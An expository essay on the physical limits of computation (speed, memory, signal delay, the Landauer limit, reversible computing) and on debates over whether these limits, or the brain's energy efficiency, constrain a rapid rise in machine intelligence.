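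If a computer's components are atoms 0.2 nanometres apart, light crosses the gap in about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, which allows about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second between neighbours. For the 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram, the total is about 10⁴³ operations per second. Jordan's argument undermines the usual derivation of the speed limit, but by this rough estimate a computer made of atoms would still fall far short of Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

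### Memory

The Bekenstein bound, which Bostrom cited in 1997, limits how much information a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, the number of bits I obeys

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

The limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. Sandberg explains why some limit must exist. Particles in a finite region with finite energy have only a finite range of possible positions and momenta, and quantum uncertainty makes values within that range indistinguishable if they are too close together. The number of distinguishable states is therefore finite, and so is the number of bits.

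A one-litre sphere has a radius of about 6.2 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound for a kilogram of matter in it is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, about 75 billion times lower. He treated the litre as a box full of light with the same total energy as the kilogram, and calculated its maximum entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system can be in, and dividing it by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, converts it into bits.

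Lloyd didn't know which kinds of particle would be present, but this hardly affects his estimate. Entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of kinds, so 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold.

The laptop would be extremely hard to use. Its memory would be at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors would also produce heat, which it would have to shed through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it could tolerate no more than about one error in every 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun.

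Storing information in ordinary matter is far more realistic. Storing one bit on each nucleus would give about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram, only about a million times less than the ultimate laptop, and experimenters have already stored bits on single atoms. Lloyd therefore thought that engineers might find it easier to approach the ultimate limit on memory than the limit on speed. Getting the information in and out would be a problem, though, because reading even 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

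Squeezing the laptop into a smaller space reduces the amount of information it can store. At the extreme, it becomes a black hole, which reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of only 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, so the bound allows it just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or a few thousand terabytes. It would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Lloyd estimated that it could perform about 10³² operations in that time, if black holes process information at all.

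### Distance and delay

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A clock cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor lasts a fifth of a nanosecond, so light covers 6 centimetres per cycle, not much more than the width of a large chip. Signals in wires travel more slowly. Markov noted in 2014 that a single cycle had become too short for a signal to cross a chip, and that wires rather than logic gates accounted for most of the delay in a circuit.

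Transhumanists of the 1990s imagined computers as large as planets, which they called "Jupiter brains". Light takes about half a second to cross the diameter of Jupiter. In a computer that size, a part that switched once every nanosecond could switch about 500 million times before a signal arrived from the far side.

Sandberg measured the problem with a ratio, the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time one basic step takes. In the human brain, a signal travelling at about 100 metres per second crosses about 10 centimetres in about a millisecond, and a neuron also needs about a millisecond for each step, so the ratio is about 1. Designers can keep the ratio low by making a machine smaller or running it more slowly.

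The trade-off limits how large a mind can be and still act as a whole. A human mind does so on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres without being slowed by signal delays. A faster mind must be proportionally smaller.

| Speed, relative to a human mind | Maximum extent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km |
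| 1,000 | 30 km |
| 1 million | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 3 cm |

The speed of light therefore allows machines that think like people but much faster. A mind a million times faster than ours could be the size of a large building. One the size of a human brain could run about 200 million times faster than ours, provided its signals travelled at the speed of light and its parts were fast enough.

Sandberg also sketched a planetary computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It couldn't be much larger, because a solid diamond ball with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres would collapse under its own weight. The processors would form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and the cables between them would fill almost all of the interior. A signal would take 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface. With processors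 that switch every picosecond, a typical message between distant points would take as long as 40 billion steps.

A large mind can work around such delays by dividing its labour. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they are aware of the heat, because lower levels of the nervous system respond without waiting for the whole brain. Sandberg suggested that a very large mind could have many more such levels. Small local parts would do most of the work quickly, and much slower levels would coordinate them. The delays would then restrict how the mind was organized, but would not stop it from thinking.

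Some problems are hard to divide this way. Markov describes a theorem that David Fisher published in 1988 about a problem that takes a single processor at least T steps. Even with unlimited processors, signals can reach only about t³ of them within t steps in three-dimensional space, and each can do at most t steps of work. The total work done in t steps is at most about t⁴, so t must be at least roughly the fourth root of T to finish the problem. A job that needs 10¹² steps on one processor would need at least about 1,000 with unlimited processors. On a flat chip, where signals reach only about t² processors, it would need at least about 10,000. Markov considered this one of the few reasonably tight limits he found.

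The speed of light also limits how fast a civilization can gather resources because, as Bostrom pointed out, the volume it can reach grows at most as the cube of its travel time. At that rate, the volume doubles each time the travel time grows by 26 percent, so settlers who have expanded for 100 years must wait another 26 years for the next doubling, and those who have expanded for 10,000 years must wait another 2,600.

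This cap has little effect on a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so a rise that took only a few years would have to rely on the solar system's matter and energy, which are plentiful. Sandberg estimated that the solar system has about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter outside the Sun, not counting hydrogen and helium, and the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

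### The heat of erasing

The fourth limit comes from thermodynamics. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. In 1961 Landauer showed that this minimum applies only when a computer destroys information.

A single gas molecule in a box can serve as a one-bit memory. In the left half it stands for 0, and in the right half for 1, with a partition between the halves. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it was before. An operator can do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. A gas of one molecule at temperature T in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V, and adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

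W = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up no hotter than before, so all of this energy has gone into the surroundings as heat.

The same result holds for any kind of memory. An unknown bit has two possible states and an erased bit has one, so erasing it reduces the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, the surroundings therefore absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

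Cooling a computer on Earth doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed for each erasure, even though the limit itself falls with temperature. A refrigerator has to pump the heat into a warmer environment, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to bring the total back to the room-temperature figure. Deep space has a background temperature of about 3 kelvin, and a computer that could radiate its heat directly into space at that temperature would need about a hundredth as much energy for each erasure.

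Physicists took half a century to test the prediction directly, because the amounts of heat are so small. In 2012 a team from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead, suspended in water, in one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead's movements to work out how much heat it gave off. The average approached kT ln 2 as they erased more slowly, and did not fall below it.

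A 2014 experiment used a computer-controlled trap that applied forces to a particle according to its measured position. In a control, the experimenters manipulated the particle in similar ways without erasing anything, and the work required could fall to zero. This is strong evidence that erasure itself requires work.

Later tests used systems more like computer memory. In 2016 researchers switched magnetic bits a few hundred nanometres or less across and measured an energy use of 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin, 44 percent above the limit. In 2018 another group erased bits in a crystal of molecular magnets at 1 kelvin and reported reaching the limit at high speed.

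A computer can reach the Landauer limit only by erasing bits infinitely slowly. In 2020 Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer calculated that the extra work needed to erase a bit in a finite time is inversely proportional to the time taken, so erasing it twice as fast doubles the extra work.

Most physicists accept the principle, and the experiments agree with it. Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, object that its standard derivations assume what they are supposed to prove.

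### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit would not apply to a computer that never erased anything, but ordinary logic erases constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and returns one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has destroyed information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, destroys nothing, because anyone can recover the input from the output.

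Designers can build any logic circuit from gates that destroy no information. Lloyd's example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the gate has lost no information because those two bits are still there.

A computer that never erases anything accumulates unwanted intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would produce as much heat as erasing them along the way. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program while keeping a record of every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. The backward run undoes each step and returns the working memory to its starting state, with only the answer added.

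Bennett's simplest method takes about twice as many steps as the original program, and its record grows with every step. A program of 10¹² steps might need room for about 10¹² entries. Better methods run the program in stages and undo each stage before the record becomes too long. Sandberg reports that a program with T steps and S bits of memory can run reversibly in a time proportional to T, with memory proportional to S × Tᵃ, where a is a positive number that the designer can make as small as desired. With a = 0.1, Tᵃ is only about 16 for a program of 10¹² steps. The formula leaves out constant factors, which grow as a gets smaller.

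Reversible computers can't avoid heat completely, because correcting an error is irreversible. It turns many possible wrong states into a single right one. The probability of an error caused by heat is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier protecting each bit, so higher barriers make these errors much rarer. At room temperature, a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, makes this factor about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Doubling the barrier squares it, to about 10⁻²¹. High barriers don't have to waste energy, because a reversible computer can recover the energy it spends on crossing them. But cosmic rays and faulty parts cause errors too, and a computer that takes in information from an unpredictable world can't always undo the steps that stored it.

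Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware is also physically reversible. A Toffoli gate made from ordinary transistors wastes as much energy as any other circuit made from them. To save energy, a circuit has to change its voltages gradually and recover the charge, which makes it slower. Adding processors can make up for the lost speed.

Progress with reversible hardware has been slow. Markov described superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that used less energy per operation than the Landauer limit for irreversible operations, but they had not scaled to large sizes. He also noted that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them, where reversible logic doesn't help. Quantum computers are reversible until someone measures the result, but they need so much error correction that they save no energy overall. In 2025 the start-up Vaire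 Computing demonstrated a silicon test chip that recovered part of the energy used by its circuits, though it still used far more than the Landauer limit. AI developers still train and run their models on irreversible chips.

### Are the bounds too loose to matter?

Participants in a 2022 LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether physical limits on computation, such as the 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second that a kilogram of matter can perform, have anything to do with intelligence. The opening post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, argued that the Landauer limit acts as a "firebreak" against a very fast rise in machine intelligence. It predicted that ordinary computers would soon come close to the limit. After that, an AI could think more only by obtaining more energy, and building power plants takes years. Quantum computers would escape the limit,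 but the contributor doubted that they would become practical before 2100.

One commenter called arguments from physical limits useless. Multiplying Lloyd's figure by the mass of the Earth gives about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations per second, about 57 orders of magnitude above the fastest supercomputer of the time. The commenter saw no reason why even 20 orders of magnitude would be too few to transform the economy, politics and AI research. Others pointed out that an AI could get more intelligence from the same computation by finding better ways to learn.

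The contributor replied that Lloyd's figure was the wrong one to use, because ordinary computers reach the Landauer limit long before. This is a good reply, although the two limits measure different things. The speed limit caps operations per second for each joule a computer contains, and the operations don't use up that energy. Landauer's limit caps erasures for each joule turned into heat, so the energy has to be supplied and the heat removed.

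Heat is the first of the four limits to matter in practice. If heat were not a constraint, a kilogram of ordinary matter might perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the power that all of humanity uses. With a more realistic kilowatt of cooling, it could erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. In a smaller example from Sandberg, a cubic centimetre that held 10¹² bits and erased each of them 10¹⁵ times per second would produce 2.8 million watts and vaporize, even if it worked exactly at the Landauer limit.

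Larger machines are harder to cool, because volume grows faster than the surface through which heat escapes. A solid ball that produced one watt per cubic centimetre and lost heat only by radiating at 1,000 kelvin could have a radius of at most 17 centimetres. Radiators and flowing coolant allow larger machines, but they take up space and push the processors further apart.

Signal delay is therefore the second limit to matter, and it conflicts with the first because packing processors closely together shortens delays but makes heat harder to remove. Markov judged that energy was the most critical concern in computer design, although the limits on communication were tighter in the mathematical sense. No present or planned machine comes near the limits on memory or on changes of state.

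The commenter was right about speed and memory. Bostrom's highest estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 23 orders of magnitude higher. That gap is too large for uncertainty about how to count operations to put the limit just above the human level.

The argument from heat deserves more attention, but it does not establish a firebreak. It depends on developers being unable to get much more intelligence out of each erased bit, reversible hardware staying impractical, and energy supplies growing slowly. These are practical constraints, and none follows from the Landauer limit. The contributor also accepted that a superhuman AI might take over the world within several years, which is faster than the decades Chalmers allowed for the whole rise from human level to superintelligence. The Landauer limit could still matter near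 the human level if the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, already operated close to that limit.

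## Is the human brain already close to the limit?

Heat would limit machine intelligence near the human level if the brain already used about the least energy that physics allows for its work. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes on LessWrong, has made the strongest case that it does. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argued that no conventional computer could do the brain's job on much less power. If so, once engineers match the brain's efficiency, ordinary hardware will have little room left for a sudden leap beyond it. If the brain instead uses a million times more energy than it needs to, chips could become a million times more efficient after matching it. Cannell thought this might take two decades at the usual pace, and much less if AI sped up the work.

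Cannell's main opponent was Yudkowsky, who had written in 2021 that the brain's computation is "half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows. He reasoned that a nerve fibre has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its membrane before it can carry another signal. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and, a few days later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

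The second reply contains a simple version of his case. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, and Cannell estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. (The usual figure for the whole brain is 20 watts, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) Each operation then uses 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 600,000 electronvolts, a unit for energies on the scale of single electrons. A brain a million times more efficient would have only 0.6 electronvolts for each operation. Cannell thought that even a single reliable on-off switch, which does less than a synapse, needs more than that.

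### The energy of a reliable switch

At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 0.018 electronvolts per erased bit. Cannell considered this figure useless for design because random thermal motion would swamp such a weak signal. He estimated that a bit with an energy of 0.02 electronvolts is wrong about half the time, and one with 0.1 electronvolts about 1 percent of the time. Reliable digital logic needs about 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

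A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and the result depends on how many charged particles cross a membrane. That number fluctuates randomly by roughly its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits of precision) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell used a round figure of 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10,000 electronvolts, and he estimated that all the brain's synapses together need a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

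The result depends on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. By the same rule, 5 bits need about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than 8 bits. He grants that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but expects the most precise ones to use most of the energy.

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another LessWrong contributor, invited experts to examine these estimates in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One participant doubted that the brain could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. A single signal crossing a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, and the cell spends energy to move each of them back. Cannell answered that the large numbers provide the precision. The participant replied that this did not explain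 why 10,000-fold redundancy was necessary.

A digital design might avoid the redundancy. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, pointed out that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally means erasing at most 16 bits, which requires a minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts. Cannell dismissed this figure because it leaves out the many switches inside a real multiplier and the wires between them. His objection is reasonable as a point about what engineers can build soon, but it doesn't show that the laws of physics require the energy those switches and wires use.

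DaemonicSigil also disputed the 1 electronvolt figure. A bit may need that much energy to stand out from the noise, but a suitably designed computer could recover most of it when erasing the bit and give off only the Landauer minimum as heat, however reliable the erasure.

Cannell's sources for the higher figure included Michael Frank, a leading researcher in reversible computing. Frank later joined the discussion of a follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, and explained that his figure applied to conventional designs, which discard all of the signal's energy at each step. More elaborate methods can in theory come closer to the Landauer limit, but they usually take longer, and the machinery that controls them uses energy too. He wanted to see a concrete mechanism analysed in detail before anyone drew conclusions for engineering.

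Erasing bits slowly produces little extra heat, but the added time would be a serious handicap for a fast chip. It would be much less of a handicap for a machine that worked at the brain's pace, because a step in a neuron lasts about a million times longer than a step in a chip.

In his exchange with DaemonicSigil, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He had never denied that reversible or quantum computers might do better, though he doubted that reversible ones would be practical any time soon.

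### The energy of a signal

Both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, so much of Cannell's case depends on the energy needed to send a signal. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumed that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit for each millimetre, close to what the wires in real chips use. For the brain, he assumed that each nerve fibre carries an average of 10 bits per second. He calculated that reliable signalling would take about 1 watt in total, which implies roughly a million kilometres of fibre. Adding the synapses gives a minimum of 1 or 2 watts, so a brain that runs on 10 or 20 watts would be within about a factor of ten of the limit.

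Other participants' most successful criticism was of the wire estimate. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) gave the example of all the digital data on Earth, which travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy.

Byrnes also explained why chips lose so much energy in their wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both because converting between the two would be very difficult. The voltage in the wires is therefore about 700 times higher than it has to be. Since the energy needed to change a wire's voltage is proportional to the square of the voltage, the loss is about 500,000 times higher.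 Tiny voltage converters, or switches with moving parts, could in principle remove most of that loss. Byrnes knew of laboratory demonstrations but didn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

Byrnes considers the match between Cannell's formula and the wires in real chips a coincidence. He could derive a similar figure from the voltage and the wire's electrical properties, without any tiles.

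Another participant found a counterexample in an ordinary product, a thick coaxial cable. With an input of one watt, a 100-metre length loses about 0.9 watts as heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

Cannell answered that thick cables save energy but take up space, so a computer full of them would be enormous. He regretted having used the word "fundamental" and restated his claim as a trade-off between small wires and efficient ones. As evidence, he noted that nerve fibres and copper wires have ended up with similar combinations of size and energy use, although evolution and engineers worked independently and with different materials. This version is more plausible, but similar compromises in nerve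 fibres and copper wires don't prove that another technology can't do better.

Superconducting wires, which have no resistance, and optical links, which lose very little light across a chip, both avoid the tile estimate. Cannell thought both impractical for the short connections that make up most of a computer. The wavelength of light is hundreds of times larger than the smallest electronic parts, and one advanced optical link used 5 picojoules to convert each bit, as much as an ordinary wire loses over 5 centimetres. DaemonicSigil was more hopeful about superconductors, some of which work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Byrnes agreed with Cannell about optical links because nobody had a plan for making them efficient enough to replace most of the wiring on a chip. These objections are practical ones about energy use, size and cooling.

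Gietelink Oldenziel split the prize among four critics in July 2023. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's views since giving a talk on them, and that the tile model was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman and still found Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. His assessment seems fair. The brain may well be an excellent computer for something made of cells that has to run on 20 watts, but nobody has shown that it is close to a fundamental limit.

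### Efficient parts and wasteful methods

Even a perfectly efficient brain could be using a poor algorithm. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some additions. If a person does this in five minutes, their brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ synaptic operations by Cannell's estimate. Even if each operation used the least energy possible, the calculation as a whole would be extremely wasteful. Cannell made an exception for such tasks in a footnote, where he called the case against the brain's efficiency at multiplying large numbers "quite strong". The implications for superintelligence depend on whether science and engineering are more like multiplication or more like vision, which evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve.

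An early commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected to its forecast because they thought the rapid rise in machine intelligence would begin when someone found algorithms as capable as the brain's, however efficient the hardware was at the time.

Cannell also made a separate argument about software, which he called "softer and less quantitative". People recognize objects within a tenth of a second to a second, which allows only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next, so the brain can't be wasting many steps. Primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains independently, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. Cannell concluded that evolution had already found the best general method, and that a vastly better one was unlikely to turn up suddenly.

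The agreement between evolution and AI research is evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Vision is also the best-understood case and perhaps the most favourable. One critic pointed out that Cannell had no comparable argument for general reasoning.

### What a machine can do with a million watts

The human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on energy from food and stay cool inside a skull. These conditions limit its size, power use and heat output, and machines exceed the brain in all three.

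| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | hundreds of watts for a chip, millions for a data centre |
| Steps per second | a few hundred at most for a typical neuron | about a billion for a transistor |
| Signal speed | up to about 100 metres per second | about half the speed of light |
| Volume | a little over a litre | as large as a building, or larger |

Transistors are so much faster than neurons that a machine could think faster than a person even under very unfavourable assumptions. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, supposes that a machine needs 1,000 consecutive transistor operations to reproduce a single neural signal. If neurons fire 100 times per second and transistors switch a billion times per second, the machine could still think 10,000 times faster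 than a person. This comparison covers only the speed of consecutive steps, not how many transistors would have to work in parallel or how much power they would use.

Cannell agreed that the brain is slow and attributed this to energy use, which rises in proportion to speed in a brain-like machine. Such a machine running a thousand times faster than the brain would need about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. In a volume the size of a head, the 10-megawatt machine would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. The slow brain with an enormous memory that evolution produced is therefore a good design.

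A data centre can be much larger than a brain and use far more power. By Cannell's own rule, a megawatt would run a machine with the brain's energy efficiency about 100,000 times faster than the brain. Its signals would travel at half the speed of light, about 1.5 million times faster than nerve signals. The machine could therefore be about 15 times as wide as a brain, or roughly 2 metres, and a signal would still cross it in as few steps as a nerve signal takes to cross the brain. It would have more than 3,000 times the brain's volume, so its heat would be much easier to remove than in a skull. A megawatt is the power of 50,000 brains, so even a machine that used a thousand times as much energy for the same thinking could do the work of 50.

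For example, Cannell calculated in his article that a 2021 graphics chip could perform as many operations as a brain but held less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 such chips together could store one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once. He thought that if researchers learned what is still unknown about the brain, they could train these copies in about a month for about $1 million. Each copy would use up to a kilowatt, perhaps a hundred times as much as a brain, and all 1,000 would use about a megawatt.

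Electricity would not make such machines too expensive. Byrnes pointed out in the prize discussion that an AI using 1,000 times the power of a brain would cost less to run than a worker on the minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 20 kilowatts it would need cost $2 an hour. Another commenter compared birds with jet aircraft. A bird may use less energy per mile, but that is a poor guide to how fast something can fly or how many passengers it can carry.

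Cannell's best reply was that large machines take time to build. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, and he noted that building new factories takes far longer than the days or weeks some people imagined an intelligence explosion would take. This is a good argument against an explosion that fast. But he also expected AI to surpass people, and in the discussion with DaemonicSigil he forecast mostly smooth progress to a singularity in about 2048. That would still be rapid on Chalmers's timescale of decades.

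### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would undergo runaway exponential growth. One was that intelligence may have limits of its own, beyond those set by the speed of light or quantum uncertainty. He saw no reason to think that humans are at or near such a limit, but equally little reason to think that it is far above them.

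His example was Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Anthropologists derived it from the finding that primate species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups. The limit on relationships therefore appears to rise with brain size, which counts against a fixed limit near the human level.

Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and he thought that the physical limits on electronic machines were probably much higher than the biological limits on brains. But he doubted that such machines could easily improve themselves. People find it much easier to get better at a task than to get better at learning. Max More made a similar point in 1998.

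In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered each of the six reasons. He agreed that limits to intelligence exist, but thought they might be so far away that machines would never reach them in practice. The rise in machine intelligence would then look like an intelligence explosion. He added that physical constants might be changing, but no accepted measurement shows this and his argument doesn't need it.

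Neither of them offered a way to measure how far human intelligence is from the limit, so the exchange is close to a draw on this point. Walsh is right that an unknown limit could be anywhere above us. But skull size, diet and the slow pace of evolution already explain why people aren't cleverer, so a limit just above human intelligence would need a separate explanation.

The AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since further work hardly changes a ball that is already nearly round. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but finds the rest of the claim mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, one would still have to show that humans are close to the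 best value. A machine with the same ratio as a person could also achieve far more by having more experience to convert and more time to convert it.

### Where machines are already ahead

Some tasks have a ceiling. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers solved completely in 2007, so no intelligence can improve on the best program. Go programs far surpassed the best human players, although people had studied the game for thousands of years. Cannell reported in 2022 that in a standard test of image recognition, trained people included the right label among their five guesses up to 95 percent of the time, and the best AI systems did so about 99 percent of the time. By late 2026, AI systems had also solved famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades.

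These results rule out a ceiling at the human level in these fields. The results in mathematics are the most informative, because a proof can require new ideas and long chains of abstract reasoning. A ceiling could still lie somewhat higher, because a superhuman result does not show how much further improvement is possible.

The same results are much weaker evidence for or against Cannell's claim, because a machine can beat people while using far more energy and practice than they do. He made this point about AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It trained on 5,000 specialized chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. He also argued that Go is such a simple world that most of a human brain is wasted on it, whereas a small, fast network suits it well. If he was right, AlphaZero surpassed the best players by playing more games, without learning more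 from each game than they did.

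## How much room is left between today's AI and the limits?

A better design could presumably have learned Go with far less computation than AlphaZero used. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how much room for improvement AI has in total, measured in effective compute. They made separate estimates for software, chip technology and the number of chips.

| Improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
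|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| More chips, running on solar power collected on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, running on the Sun's whole output | about 9 more |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. If AI also improved chip technology, the total would be about 18. If AI and robots built the chips as well, it would be about 23 on Earth's solar energy and 32 on the Sun's whole output. (An earlier version put software at 13, which made every total one higher.)

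Davidson and colleagues call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also leave out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit.

### Better chips

The chip estimate is the easiest to check because it starts from a law of physics. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assumed arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two of these numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, and they rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing gives the limit for computers that erase information:

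3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

By one estimate, today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The limit for irreversible computing is 3 million times higher, and reversible computing could in principle go beyond it.

The figure for today's chips is about right if they use low-precision numbers, which take less energy to multiply. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. At Rahman's growth rate of 40% a year, leading chips would reach about 5 × 10¹² by 2026. The energy figures in Caballo Compute's *The Physics of Intelligence* imply about 9 × 10¹² for Nvidia's newer B200, apparently at lower precision.

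A data centre is less efficient than its chips alone. The largest data centre that Epoch AI listed in 2026 has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That comes to about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, less than half the figure for the H100 alone, because the site also powers cooling and other equipment.

Present chip technology will run out of room long before the Landauer limit. Nearly all chips use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can become. They counted the energy that an operation uses in transistors and in wires:

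energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They didn't know the exact value of any of these quantities, so they gave each a range. For a 4-bit operation, they allowed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each. They then drew random values from the ranges many times to see the spread of results. The typical limit was 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. Assuming that energy use rises with the square of the precision, they put the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 200 times better than the H100. They considered anything from 50 to 1,000 times plausible.

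If chips became 40 percent more efficient each year from 2022, they would be 200 times more efficient by about 2038. Progress would stop around 2034 if the limit were a 50-fold gain, and around 2043 if it were 1,000-fold. AI that sped up chip design would bring these dates forward. Engineers could get past the CMOS limit by switching to another technology, but they would need to have one ready.

Most of the six orders of magnitude therefore depend on hardware that nobody has built. Even at the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, a 4-bit operation would use as much energy as erasing about 70,000 bits at the Landauer limit.

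The assumption of 10 erasures per operation is also optimistic. By the rule that energy rises with the square of the precision, 8-bit arithmetic would take 120 to 12,000 switches per operation. If each switch erased one bit at the Landauer limit, chips could become 2,500 to 250,000 times more efficient than 10¹³ FLOP per joule (3.4 to 5.4 orders of magnitude). To get by with only 10 erasures, a circuit would already have to be mostly reversible, carrying out nearly all the intermediate steps of a multiplication without erasing anything.

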